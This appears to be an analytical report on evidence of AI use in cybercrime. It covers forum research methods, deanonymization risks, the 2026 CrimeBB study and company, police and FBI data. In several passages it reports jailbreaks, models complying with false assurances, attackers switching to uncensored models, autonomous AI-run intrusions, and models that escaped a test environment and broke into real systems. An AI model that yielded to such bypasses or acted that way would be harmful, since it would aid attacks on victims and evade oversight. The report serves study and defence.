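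The rates for real interviews are much lower. Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI, after removing identifying details. According to *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), the script for one group told people that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you". Wen and Li found verified matches for 43 of the interviews (3.4%), and *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) found 53 (4.2%). These are minimums, because nobody outside the company has a full list of names to check against. Scientists seem easier to identify, since they talk about research they have published. Lermen and colleagues' system correctly named nine of 33 scientists who had discussed their past work, as far as the team could verify.

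None of these experiments tested people who were hiding from the police. Offenders have good reason not to mention their employer or home town, and Lermen and colleagues accept that their subjects were probably easier to identify than most. But two criminal accounts can be linked without such details. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026) uses writing style in dark web adverts to link sellers' accounts across markets.

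Older promises of anonymity therefore hold only in some cases. Removing usernames no longer adequately protects people in a public collection of complete posts, though publishing only totals for large groups is about as safe as it ever was. Some of the researchers whom Hutchings and Holt interviewed had published excerpts but never let outsiders see whole transcripts, in case someone combined the details to identify a participant, and that precaution still makes sense. Teams should now promise specific steps like these, because they can't guarantee anonymity.

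Wrong matches are also dangerous. Suppose someone uses a system to match 10,000 forum accounts to a database of named professionals, but only 100 of the accounts' owners are in it. The system correctly names 45 of them and wrongly names someone for 1% of the other 9,900 accounts. That produces 45 correct names and 99 wrong ones, so more than two-thirds of the names would belong to people with no connection to the account.

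A stricter system would make fewer false matches but miss more people. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, one version could still find about 9% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it reported would be correct.

### Storing and analysing the data

Collecting only text reduces the legal risk and spares staff from seeing disturbing images. A team can also remove victims' details from the text. The arithmetic check that Franklin and colleagues applied to card numbers could help software find them and replace each one with a note that a number was there. The team can also replace usernames with codes and store the key separately.

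Hutchings and Holt's interviewees encrypted their files, locked disks in filing cabinets and kept some computers off the internet. Some also deleted data they no longer needed. One removed identifying details while transcribing each interview and then deleted the recording. Deleting data the study does not need also limits what a careless colleague with the password can expose, a risk that remains even when encryption protects the files from theft.

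Sending forum posts to a cloud model creates another copy outside the team's control. *Large Language Models in Qualitative Research* (2024) found that researchers were unsure whether they could upload even anonymised material and had few easy-to-use private alternatives. Jeannot and colleagues used ChatGPT 5.2 to extract details such as prices from forum posts. Removing usernames first reduces the risk, but searching for the remaining text may still lead to the original post.

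Running a model on the team's own computer avoids the extra copy. Wen and Li's results show that downloadable models have improved a great deal, but the largest need expensive hardware, and a team would still have to test any model on forum slang. Better downloadable models also help people who want to unmask members, because no company can see what they ask the models to do.

Teams should turn off web search when labelling posts, whichever model they use. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that AI agents sometimes identified people without being asked to, so a researcher who only wanted a summary could end up with someone's name.

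### Licensed access or public release

Public release gives the most people a chance to find mistakes, and might have settled the dispute over Silk Road 2. But a team cannot take back a public dataset. Lermen and colleagues' web-search system cost $1 to $4 per profile, so trying it on 1,000 accounts would cost at most about $4,000. Some datasets are also useful to offenders. Medeiros and colleagues withheld theirs partly because it would have served as a directory of tools for making sexual images of real people.

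Licensed access lets the people who run an archive such as CrimeBB know who has the data and hold them to an agreement. It also causes delays and excludes most journalists and independent researchers. A licence does not stop approved users from uncovering things members had hidden. *Can We Unmask the Underground?* used CrimeBB to predict interactions between members that the public posts do not show. Agreements should therefore limit what researchers may do with the data as well as who may have it.

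Medeiros and colleagues published their codebook, annotation tool and database queries, and offered the full data to academics on request. Others can therefore apply the method elsewhere, but long-term access to the original data depends on the team continuing to answer requests. Lermen and colleagues released neither their data nor their code, which makes their success rates harder to check.

Funders that require open data can make it harder to protect the people involved. One of Hutchings and Holt's interviewees complied by letting people read the material only in person at an archive. The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council exempts personal and sensitive data from its requirement.

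A study that counts posts about AI should probably publish its search terms, codebook, monthly totals and error rates, and share the posts only under licence. Readers can find many errors from the totals alone, such as the three months missing from Sundriyal and colleagues' average for Dread.

### Police requests and support for staff

Teams should decide before collecting data what they will give the police. One of Hutchings and Holt's interviewees refused general requests for data. Another had told the ethics board and participants that police would get data only if the law required it. This gave the researcher a clear basis for refusing an informal request, though a court can still order disclosure. Handing over data voluntarily could also provoke retaliation.

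The rule needs exceptions for serious danger to victims. Medeiros and colleagues found posts that referred to or targeted minors and reported the thread to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Reporting one thread to protect a child is very different from giving police a database of everyone on the forum.

Text alone can be distressing, and the people who label it may be students who find it hard to refuse the work. Medeiros and colleagues avoided images and took breaks when they needed them, which is a reasonable minimum. A team could also let people opt out of particular subjects, divide the worst material among its members and pay for counselling.

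To guard against retaliation, some of Hutchings and Holt's interviewees limited where their home addresses and phone numbers appeared, including on the electoral roll. University IT staff should also know about the project. One potential participant sent a researcher a list of possible security weaknesses at the university, and its security team spent the weekend fixing them.

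## The 2026 study of AI use on cybercrime forums, step by step

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas wanted to know how interested forum members are in generative AI, whether they have adopted it, and whether it has changed the economics of cybercrime. The paper went through peer review for the 25th Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, and its latest version covers threads up to July 2026.

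The title names two possible futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", a phrase from an anime series, AI agents do most of the work of a criminal gang, so one person can run a business that used to need several suppliers. In "Vibercrime", coding assistants make skilled people somewhat faster and help more beginners get started in cybercrime, but the businesses change little. The team concluded that up to the end of 2025, even the second description probably overstated the change.

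### From 808,526 threads to 3,203

The team searched CrimeBB for 13 terms, including "GPT", "Claude", "vibe coding", "prompt" and "model". It took every thread on boards whose names matched a term, plus the whole of any other thread with a match in its title or posts. This produced 808,526 threads up to 10 December 2025. The team then dropped threads started before November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, which left 97,895.

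88% of the matching threads were older than ChatGPT, and hardly any of those can be about modern chatbots. CrimeBB goes back to 2002, so the discarded threads average roughly 34,000 a year, compared with about 31,000 a year from November 2022. If the search had mostly found discussion of generative AI, the rate should have jumped. The search terms "prompt" and "model" are probably the reason it didn't, since people also use them when discussing command lines and phones. Forum activity has declined over the years, which may hide some of the increase, but many of the 97,895 remaining threads must have nothing to do with AI. They are a sampling frame for finding discussion of AI, and quoting the number as a count of AI threads would be a mistake.

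Dropping the older threads also removed the baseline, so the study can track changes since ChatGPT's release but can't compare them with earlier activity. The team assumed that members start new threads for new subjects, which is reasonable for a debate about vibe coding but less so for a seller who has kept one sales thread going since 2020 and added an AI feature in 2024.

The search could also miss relevant threads because it matched "AI" only in capitals and its general terms were all in English. A Russian thread that used the Russian word for AI would have matched only if someone in it also used one of the listed terms, such as "GPT".

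Two people then read and coded 3,203 threads. These contain far fewer posts than the 100 million that the University of Edinburgh says the study analysed, which is roughly the size of the whole archive.

### Why the three samples gave different pictures

| Sample | How the team chose the threads | Threads | Share of coded threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random, spread across forums and dates | 300 | 9% |
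| Topic-based | At random, after software had sorted the threads into topics | 300 | 9% |
| Model-selected | Every thread that a language model flagged as related to vibe coding or "vibe hacking" | 2,603 | 81% |

The topic software grouped similar threads into 122 topics, each with at least ten threads, and left threads that fit no topic unassigned. The team judged 11 of the topics to be about AI. Others were about subjects such as welcoming new members.

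To test this, the team looked at six boards on one site devoted to AI. The software had not assigned 43.7% of their threads to any topic, so at most 56% were in an AI topic. If other boards are similar, the real number of AI threads is at least 1.8 times the number in the AI topics. The trends over time could still be right if the software missed the same share every month, though new uses of AI are the easiest to miss.

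For the third sample, the team used gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model that it could run on its own server. The model classified each thread by whether its members had used vibe coding, talked about it, changed how they worked because of it, or overcome a barrier with it. It put the remaining 95,292 threads (97.3%) in "other". That category included some threads about AI, such as those about filling spam websites with ChatGPT's text, so 97.3% is not the share of threads without AI.

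The flagged threads were longer, more detailed and more obviously relevant than the rest, but the team says that using them alone gives "a wholly misleading characterisation of activity". The random and topic-based samples contained ways of using AI that were far more common on the forums. These did not appear among the flagged threads at all, because the team had asked the model to look for vibe coding.

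Pooling the three samples would be almost as bad. About 80% of the flagged threads, or roughly 2,080, were relevant. They make up 65% of all the coded threads but only about 2% of the 97,895 threads. The random sample has the opposite weakness, since at a rate of 2%, 300 threads would include about six on vibe coding. Reading all three samples makes sense, as long as nobody reports percentages from the combined total.

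The model almost never applied the finer labels correctly. It put 244 threads under "changed practice" and 106 under "overcoming a barrier", and the coders found the errors when they read the flagged threads. The errors matter because these two labels bear most directly on whether AI makes a difference. The team had tried the model on 100 threads beforehand and thought the results acceptable, but fewer than five of those threads had either label. In the full run, which took four days, the two labels together applied to about one thread in 280. Reading 50 threads from each category before using any of the labels would have been a better test.

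### What the 2,603 flagged threads imply

If about 2,080 of the flagged threads were relevant, the total number of relevant threads depends on the model's recall, which nobody measured.

| If the model found | Relevant threads in total | Share of the 97,895 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of them | About 2,300 | 2.4% |
| 50% of them | About 4,200 | 4.3% |
| 25% of them | About 8,300 | 8.5% |

So talk of vibe coding could be two or four times as common as the flagged threads suggest. Reading a random sample of the 95,292 threads in "other" could narrow this down. If none of the *n* sampled threads are relevant, the true share of relevant threads in that category is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence).

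| Threads read | Relevant threads found | Relevant threads the model probably missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | At most about 950 | At least 69% |
| 1,000 | 0 | At most about 290 | At least 88% |
| 1,000 | 10 | About 460 to 1,740 | 54% to 82% |

Reading 1,000 threads at two minutes each would take about 33 hours. The team could get a rougher answer with little extra work, because its coders have already read 300 randomly chosen threads, and the model probably put about 290 of those in "other". The team would only have to report how many of the threads in "other" were about vibe coding, and correct for how it spread the sample across forums and dates.

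None of this would show how common AI use is in general, because the model was only looking for coding and hacking.

### Findings by type of crime

| Activity | What members described up to December 2025 | What the team did not find |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from dark AI | Requests for free access, speculation, complaints about unusable code | Significant evidence that it had helped beginners learn or build working tools |
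| Hacking and malware | Help with routine code, mostly for people who could already program | Credible accounts of finding new software flaws or making malware harder to detect |
| Running criminal services | Very little | A market for AI that sets up servers or manages infected computers |
| Spam websites and e-books | Mass-produced text, often earning only a few hundred dollars a week | Many methods that worked without a lot of human editing |
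| Romance scams and eWhoring | Generated pictures and messages, cloned voices | Signs that more than a small minority earned a steady income |
| Deepfake fraud against companies | Mostly news stories and speculation | Real discussion of successful use |

Most of the coding success stories came from members' day jobs and hobbies. For attack tools, members still relied on scripts other people had written. Some said AI coding help was useful only to people who could already spot its mistakes.

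The main use of AI was in get-rich-quick schemes, such as spam websites that earn money from adverts. This is partly because the CrimeBB archive includes forums devoted to passive income and to manipulating search results. Much of this activity, such as selling chatbot-written e-books about cryptocurrency, is also legal and hard to describe as cybercrime.

AI also hurt some of these businesses. Spammers complained that Google's AI summaries were drawing visitors away from their sites. Romance scammers thought that some lonely people were turning to chatbots instead, and that the remaining targets had become more suspicious. Members may be wrong about why their incomes fell, but they have little obvious reason to invent these explanations. Estimates of AI's effect on fraud should therefore allow for some schemes becoming less profitable.

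The team also concluded that AI companies' safeguards slow beginners down fairly well. From late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Many moved to free models that they could run themselves, which were slower and generally much worse. The complaints are good evidence that beginners were struggling, but weaker evidence about everyone else. Companies are more likely to notice a jailbreak once it is public, so anyone with a good one has a strong reason to keep it private, and forums will tend to be full of jailbreaks that no longer work.

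Prices may be more informative than complaints. In 2023 one member advertised fake nude images of real people at $1 each, or 90 for $75. The team suggests tracking such prices, since customers should pay less for something that mainstream models will readily make. But prices would also fall if free models improved, even if the companies' safeguards stayed the same.

### What changed in the first half of 2026

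The update to July 2026 is based on 175,290 threads. The team put it in a separate section because AI coding grew rapidly in the software industry around the start of the year, and then on the forums.

From January, many members took up Claude for vibe coding. They mostly used it for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs, and much less for tasks specific to crime. Beginners still complained that they could not get useful results, and complaints about AI-written projects that had become hard to maintain were much more common. Check Point Research, part of a security company, gives a similar account of January and February. It calls criminal adoption widespread but uneven, and says that combining expertise with AI set the better work apart.

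Jailbreaks became more elaborate, with some members combining several tools to get an answer. Requests and adverts for AI-related services increased, and obvious scams became much more common, often offering fake access to Claude. These fake offers suggest that sellers expect demand for real access.

The update shows that forum members use AI a lot, so the popular reading that they have barely adopted it is out of date. The team's remaining claim is that this use has not led to major changes in hacking. Members reported less software work and falling prices for it, and several announced finished AI-assisted projects, then complained that they could not make money from them. This is what one would expect if coding had become easier for everyone at once. AI could then be saving a great deal of labour without making any one member rich, and a researcher looking only for success stories would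 miss this benefit.

### Would real gains have left a trace?

The paper's main conclusion depends on an argument from silence. If AI had led to large gains in hacking, members would have sold tools and shared tutorials, but the team found little of either.

How much the silence proves depends on how likely a trace was in the first place. Let *p* be the chance, before looking, that a gain is real, and let *v* be the chance that a real gain would leave a trace that researchers would find. If they find nothing, the chance that the gain is real falls to

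*p*(1 − *v*) / (1 − *pv*)

Suppose someone starts out thinking that a gain is as likely as not:

| Chance that a real gain would leave a trace researchers would find | Chance that the gain is real, after they find none |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |

Finding no posts about a gain is strong evidence against one if the study had a 90% chance of detecting it, but very little evidence if the chance was 10%. A 90% chance is hard to reach because members have to post about the gain, they have to do it on a forum in the archive, and the researchers have to notice. If the chances of these are 80%, 70% and 90%, the chance of all three is only about 50%.

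The team found many guides to using AI for spam websites, where it did help, which is decent evidence that members would post about AI if it helped them. The guides work like a control in an experiment, because they show that the method can detect a gain when there is one. But people who run spam schemes have always sold guides to each other, so they are weaker evidence about other kinds of crime.

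The researchers also had a good chance of noticing a breakthrough if forum members had described one. One coder read more than 20,000 further discussions. The paper says that these came from the three samples, but those contain only 3,203 threads, so it is unclear what the paper counts as a discussion. If the discussions were separate threads drawn at random from the 97,895, and ten of the 97,895 described a breakthrough, the coder would have had about a 90% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. The 600 threads in the random and topic-based samples would not have been enough on their own. Even if 100 threads had described a particular use of AI, a random sample of 600 would miss all of them about half the time.

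Another study supports this finding. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* describes an analysis of 163 threads from 21 forums between January and July 2025, so it does not cover 2026. This seems to be the study that Hughes, Collier and Thomas cite as finding very little successful use of dark AI. Its forums included XSS and Exploit.in, which have a more professional reputation than most beginners' boards. This is some evidence that the result does not come only from beginners.

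The study's weakest assumption is that the posts would be in the archive. The team used forums that anyone can join, and acknowledges that invitation-only groups may differ and that some communities may have moved to Discord, Telegram and YouTube. It argues that if AI had transformed crime there, some of the methods should have spread back to the forums. That seems right for methods that are easy to copy, given enough time, but a group that sells nothing and recruits by invitation could keep a method to itself for much longer.

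### When silence is weak evidence

The argument is strongest against a claim like "chatbots let beginners write working malware". Beginners are the main users of open forums, they like to show off, and someone who had found a reliable way to do this could sell lessons. The lack of posts describing such success up to the end of 2025 is fairly good evidence that few beginners had managed it by then.

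It is much weaker for anything that loses value when others learn about it, such as newly discovered software flaws and working jailbreaks.

It also works poorly for private deals. *Under the Underground* (2018) examined leaked data from three forums and found little overlap between the people members talked to in public and those they messaged privately. On Nulled.io, Hoheisel and colleagues found that 46% of the members who started threads also sent private messages. Ambiguous "grey" posts predicted private messaging better than openly criminal ones did, so some of the people who do business in private may look fairly harmless in public. But nobody can attract strangers without some kind of public advert, so a lack of adverts is more informative than a lack of visible deals.

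When members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others usually told them to use a mainstream AI company's agent. No criminal market grew up around this useful capability because the legitimate product was good enough. The team's own data pose a serious problem for its argument, because criminals have less need of specialist sellers as ordinary models improve.

Security companies describe the same shift. Flashpoint says that criminals who run models on their own machines no longer need to buy access or talk to developers on public forums. ThreatDown found malicious AI tools for sale on ordinary websites with pricing pages and checkouts. In July 2026 it also counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that their makers labelled as free of safeguards. These companies sell protection against such threats, and a model without safeguards may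 have no criminal users, but their reports still give good reason to expect fewer sales on forums. Tutorials should decline less, since people wrote plenty of guides to making e-books with ChatGPT, which was also a mainstream product.

The team interprets declines in discussion inconsistently. Talk of automating articles peaked early and then declined, and the team suggests that the methods had started to work, so people had less to discuss. Talk of dark AI has also declined since early 2024, which the team attributes to users' disappointment with the product. Both interpretations are plausible, because members who automated articles had reported successes before the decline, while dark AI customers mostly had not. But a decline in discussion alone can't show whether people have adopted a tool or lost interest in it.

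By 2026, AI activity was more visible on the forums. Sophos saw members sharing prompt templates and workflows, and since January it has noted more offers to hire people who can use AI for others. Trellix, another security company, identified several AI products on major forums in the first half of the year, covering every stage of an attack. The study's team had said real gains would produce this kind of evidence, and its own update also reports more of it. The team can no longer point to a lack of trade, although credible success stories are still missing.

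Another explanation for the silence is that many criminals have not tried very hard. *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that criminals innovate when their profits fall and tend to stick with whatever works until then. It cites Hughes, Collier and Thomas, so it is not independent support for their findings. But if it is right, a quiet forum shows that members are comfortable with their old methods, and is little evidence of what AI could do for them if those methods stopped paying.

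Press reports from 2026 suggest that some hackers have gained a lot from AI. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a beginner who breached 14 companies. IBTimes UK's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Told Cursor AI It Was a 'Test'* (2026) reported that a ransomware group had used a commercial coding agent against seven companies. In October, IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reported that one hacker had used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites. A few cases like these are compatible with the team's claim that hacking as a whole has not changed much, because that claim is about how widely the gains have spread.

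New methods take time to spread. In the study's data, talk of jailbreaks and resold OpenAI credit rose only some months after ChatGPT came out. If beginners first became able to break into companies in the spring of 2026, threads up to July could easily contain no sign of it. Guides and adverts should then start to appear in threads from late 2026. If there are still none by the middle of 2027, their absence will be much better evidence against this than it is now.

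## Comparing forum findings with company, police and victim data

Company, police and victim data cover some of the offenders whom forum posts miss. Triangulation means checking a finding against sources whose errors have different causes. If two security companies study careless attackers, both will miss the careful ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

| Source | Whose activity gets in | Who decides that AI was involved | Unit of count | Can outsiders check it? |
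|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | Users whom one AI company caught | Nobody has to, but the company decides whether the use was malicious | Accounts or selected cases | Rarely, because the company keeps the chats |
| Exposed prompt logs | Attackers who left files where others could find them | Usually clear from the files | Cases | Only if the finders share the files |
| Malware samples | Programs that victims or defenders find | An analyst, from the code | Programs | Yes, if someone shares the sample |
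| Decoy servers | Whoever attacks the decoy | A researcher, from the visitor's behaviour | Connections or attacks | Only with the traffic records |
| Police interviews | Suspects whom police have identified | The suspect, unless a seized device confirms it | People or cases | Mostly through court files |
| FBI complaints | Victims who report a crime | Mostly the victim | Complaints and dollars | The totals are public, the complaints are not |

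### Accounts that AI companies have banned

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to classify what each user had asked Claude to do. Of these accounts, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network.

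The team chose these accounts from Anthropic's bans because they had enough detail to classify, so the sample is not random and probably favours heavy users. An account may also belong to a victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use someone's account.

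Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the user's threat profile, how much Claude contributed, and the observed or potential impact. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The team accepts that better detection may explain part of the rise. For detection to explain all of it, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at catching riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones, because the ratio of riskier to low-risk accounts rose from 0.50 to 1.28. That would be a large change in six months, though a new detection tool could start catching users that the old ones missed.

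They say the number of people misusing AI in this way is also growing, but the evidence they give is this percentage, which could rise even if the number fell.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different points in their work. But a company can sometimes match its records to outside evidence. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), investigators linked banned accounts to Russian-speaking criminals who had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel. In a second case study with the same main title, *Cyber Operation* (2025), the email address for one ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

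A shared detail such as an email address is much better evidence that two reports are connected than a general resemblance between them. A forum researcher could ask a company to check a member's claim using such a detail, but would have to tell the company whom they suspected.

### Logs that attackers left exposed

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published a study of files that AI coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor had left behind when attackers used them, including the attackers' prompts and standing instructions. The attackers had put the files online by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

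The logs cover several companies' models, and some record what the model did on the attacker's computer and whether it worked. But nobody knows how many attackers left no files behind. Those who expose their own logs may be less competent than attackers in general, so the study may understate what AI-assisted attackers can do.

Even with the logs, it can be hard to tell whether AI contributed to a crime. One Turkish-speaking attacker broke into hundreds of file-sharing programs and used the computers running them to mine cryptocurrency. At the peak, 582 miners were connected, and payments reached the attacker's wallet. The attacker also used AI heavily on the same servers, but Talos found no conversation that directly connected AI to the mining tools, so this use is not good evidence that AI contributed to the crime.

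Talos also had to judge which users were criminals. One user had listed the systems that a client allowed them to test, and Talos thought they were probably a legitimate researcher. Talos found some signs that another user, a Brazilian Portuguese speaker, was a paid consultant, but this user had also run an attack that tried about 1.9 million passwords without getting in.

### Malware samples, decoy servers and police interviews

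Some malware contains direct evidence of AI use. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes PROMPTSPY, an Android program that sends a description of the phone's screen to one of Google's Gemini models and acts on the reply. The security company ESET found it first, and Google's analysts then discovered further functions. The program's code cannot show how many phones it infected. Google found no apps containing it on its app store.

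AI use is harder to judge when analysts have to infer it from the style of the code. The same report describes a criminal group's program for exploiting a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped find the flaw and write the program. The code was full of tutorial-like comments and included an invented severity score. Google did not think the group had used Gemini, so it had no chats to confirm the model's role.

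The program's style is good evidence that a model wrote it but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the code. Google's better argument that a model found it is that the flaw was a kind of logic error that models are good at spotting. The group may never have used the program, because Google worked with the software's maker to disrupt the plan.

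A decoy server, or honeypot, is a computer that researchers put online for attackers to find. It has no real users, so almost every visitor is scanning or attacking it. It is hard to tell an AI agent from an ordinary script, because both are fast and repetitive. Decoys also tend to attract people who scan the whole internet, and will probably miss a spy targeting a single ministry.

Monitoring data from real computers can mistakenly include legitimate AI use. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Found Triggering Endpoint Security Rules Built to Catch Attackers* reports that in a week of Sophos data from June 2026, developers' own AI assistants set off alarms meant for human intruders. A count of suspicious AI activity on company networks could therefore consist largely of employees' ordinary work.

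Police interviews, like researchers' interviews, can cover how a gang worked before it had a chatbot. But a suspect might exaggerate the AI's role to seem less responsible, or hide it to seem less organised. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network where some workers may have been victims of trafficking. Such a worker could know how the staff used ChatGPT but fear prosecution for describing it. A seized computer would help check what people say in these interviews.

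### The FBI's count of AI complaints

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints linked to AI, with reported losses of $893 million. PPC Land, a marketing news site, puts the total across all complaints at 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses. Complaints linked to AI therefore made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of reported losses.

PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* says these complaints "contained references to" AI. Other sources use stronger language for the same data. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes part of the money as "confirmed to be AI-assisted fraud", and *All the Pieces Matter!* refers to complaints "involving AI-enabled fraud".

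The weaker wording is safer because victims often cannot tell whether a scammer used AI. They may recognise a deepfake video, but they usually cannot know whether a chatbot wrote a message. Others may mention AI only because the scammer claimed to sell an AI trading system. This could matter a lot, since investment scams account for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI losses.

The formula for correcting a classifier's count also works for victims. Let *r* be the share of AI-assisted crimes in which the victim mentions AI, and *f* the share of other complaints that mention it anyway. With 2.2% of all complaints mentioning AI, three guesses give very different answers:

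| Victims who mention AI when criminals used it (*r*) | Victims who mention it when they did not (*f*) | True share of complaints involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 1% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 2% | 2.7% |

The FBI says its figures could be too low, according to iTnews. The second row shows how they could be far too low, but increasing false mentions from 1% to 2% removes most of the difference.

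The average reported loss was about $39,900 in AI complaints, compared with $20,300 in the rest. This difference may come from the type of scam, so it doesn't show that AI doubles what a scammer can steal. Investment scams make up 71% of the AI losses but only 41% of all losses, based on the FBI's figure of $8.6 billion for these scams. ASIS International describes them as long cons in which victims often invest large sums.

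The data cannot show a trend yet, because the centre's 2025 report was its first to have a section on AI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. All these figures also leave out people who never file a complaint. AARP, a US organisation for older people, thinks reported losses are likely only a fraction of the real total.

### Does AI help novices?

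The 2026 forum study found beginners still complaining that AI gave them nothing useful. Talos is slightly more positive about novices, finding that they could build malicious tools that technically worked but struggled to improve them. One user who understood little about programming got a model to write software for knocking websites offline, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs. The model then resisted requests to fix and extend the software.

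Talos concluded that a person's existing skill largely determines what they can do with AI. Guru and colleagues seem to disagree. They found a correlation of only 0.28 between technical skill and the rest of the risk score, which means skill accounts for about 8% of its variation.

Talos looked at what attackers managed to build and do, while the risk score measures how worrying an account's use of AI is. Guru and colleagues say the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. A beginner who asks for help with a serious break-in could score highly and still fail, so AI may be making novices more ambitious without making them much more successful.

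Anthropic went further in September 2026, writing that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". One of its examples is a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations and included two undergraduates. But the students were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The case is good evidence that a small team can now do the work of a large one, but much weaker evidence about what beginners can do.

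Talos describes a similar case, in which a French-speaking attacker used AI to turn public research on a software flaw into a system for stealing passwords and other credentials. The attacker collected data from 54 (0.6%) of the 9,180 hosts on the target list. Talos rated this person as a novice-to-intermediate programmer but an intermediate attacker. AI probably helps someone who lacks one skill much more than someone who lacks all of them.

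The sources disagree more sharply about safeguards. The forum study concluded that safeguards slow beginners down, but Talos found that they gave little protection and that models often complied when given a simple false assurance.

Part of the difference may come from dates, since the forum study's main sample ended in December 2025. Differences in which offenders each source captures probably matter more, because someone who gives up after a refusal leaves a short log or none but may well complain on a forum. The requests differ too. Axios quotes Talos's Nick Biasini saying that models have to support people whose job is finding security flaws, which makes it hard to refuse the same request from a criminal.

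The Talos logs and the forum study also agree in part. One Spanish-speaking attacker in the logs spent a lot of time arguing with a model that refused to help, then switched to an uncensored one that did the work. The forum study described beginners also switching to unrestricted models, with worse results. In both cases the safeguards slowed people down, but they seem to have stopped only the less skilled.

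### Does AI automate intrusions?

There is strong evidence that some attackers now leave most of a break-in to AI. Anthropic describes an affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, who stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. CyberInsider reports that Google found a criminal who used several agents to build and launch a large credential-theft campaign in under six hours. Talos describes a toolkit called Hephaestus that ran attacks without human help and broke into a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia.

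These cases come from a model company's own records, investigations of break-ins and files that attackers exposed. A single kind of error is unlikely to explain all of them, so the evidence is easily strong enough for the fourth rung, use in crime.

It is much less clear how common this is. Anthropic says AI carried out or directed most of the operations in its September report, but it chose those cases because they were notable and says they "aren't typical misuse". Guru and colleagues recorded 13,873 actions across the 832 banned accounts, and only 0.7% were lateral movement. The September cases are also more recent, covering December 2025 to August 2026. The two Anthropic reports therefore don't contradict each other, and neither gives the share of all intrusions that AI automates.

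Google's public statements are broader than this evidence. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* takes its title from a remark by Google's John Hultquist, which is an assumption rather than a count. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says that attackers increasingly use systems of several agents. Google announced this edition under the line "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived" in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which also promotes a Google security product. The claim could still be true, but the individual cases are better evidence than the slogan.

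Activity is also easier to count than success. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Check Point recovered criminals' set-ups of an attack tool called ARTEX. In one campaign, its agents produced over 400,000 messages across 292 targets without further instructions. The message count does not measure how many targets the agents broke into. In the Talos logs, one user's assistant took more than 4,200 actions. It found recordings from live camera services, but its later attempt to take over a server failed.

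Talos also argues that attackers are already using AI agents, citing an incident in which AI models escaped a test environment and broke into real systems. The models were taking part in an authorised evaluation with relaxed safeguards. The incident is evidence of what models can do, but not of criminal use, because no criminal was involved.

The largest gap in forum data is government hackers, who have little need to sell tools or find customers in public. Google reported in May that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test ways to exploit them. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking operator who had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operator used AI agents to check whether security products had detected the malware and, if so, to rebuild it.

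Anthropic says its findings about this operator fit public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. Microsoft had also reported in July 2026 that the operator reached victims through hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft's report is an outside check on the attack method, but only Anthropic could see what the operator asked Claude to do.

The forum study left out government hackers, so these cases do not conflict with its finding of no major change in hacking.

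### Does AI increase fraud?

OpenAI's investigation of the Cambodian network began with a lead from WhatsApp. The scammers used ChatGPT to invent people, write and translate messages to targets, and create images of forged documents. They also used it for office work, including keeping records of their workers' debts.

Posts on Dread's boards about carrying out fraud hardly mentioned AI, but OpenAI's records show that at least some organised groups use it while talking to victims. The lack of posts is therefore weak evidence against such use. But Dread's own members, who are probably not the offenders in OpenAI's records, may in fact rarely use AI to carry out fraud.

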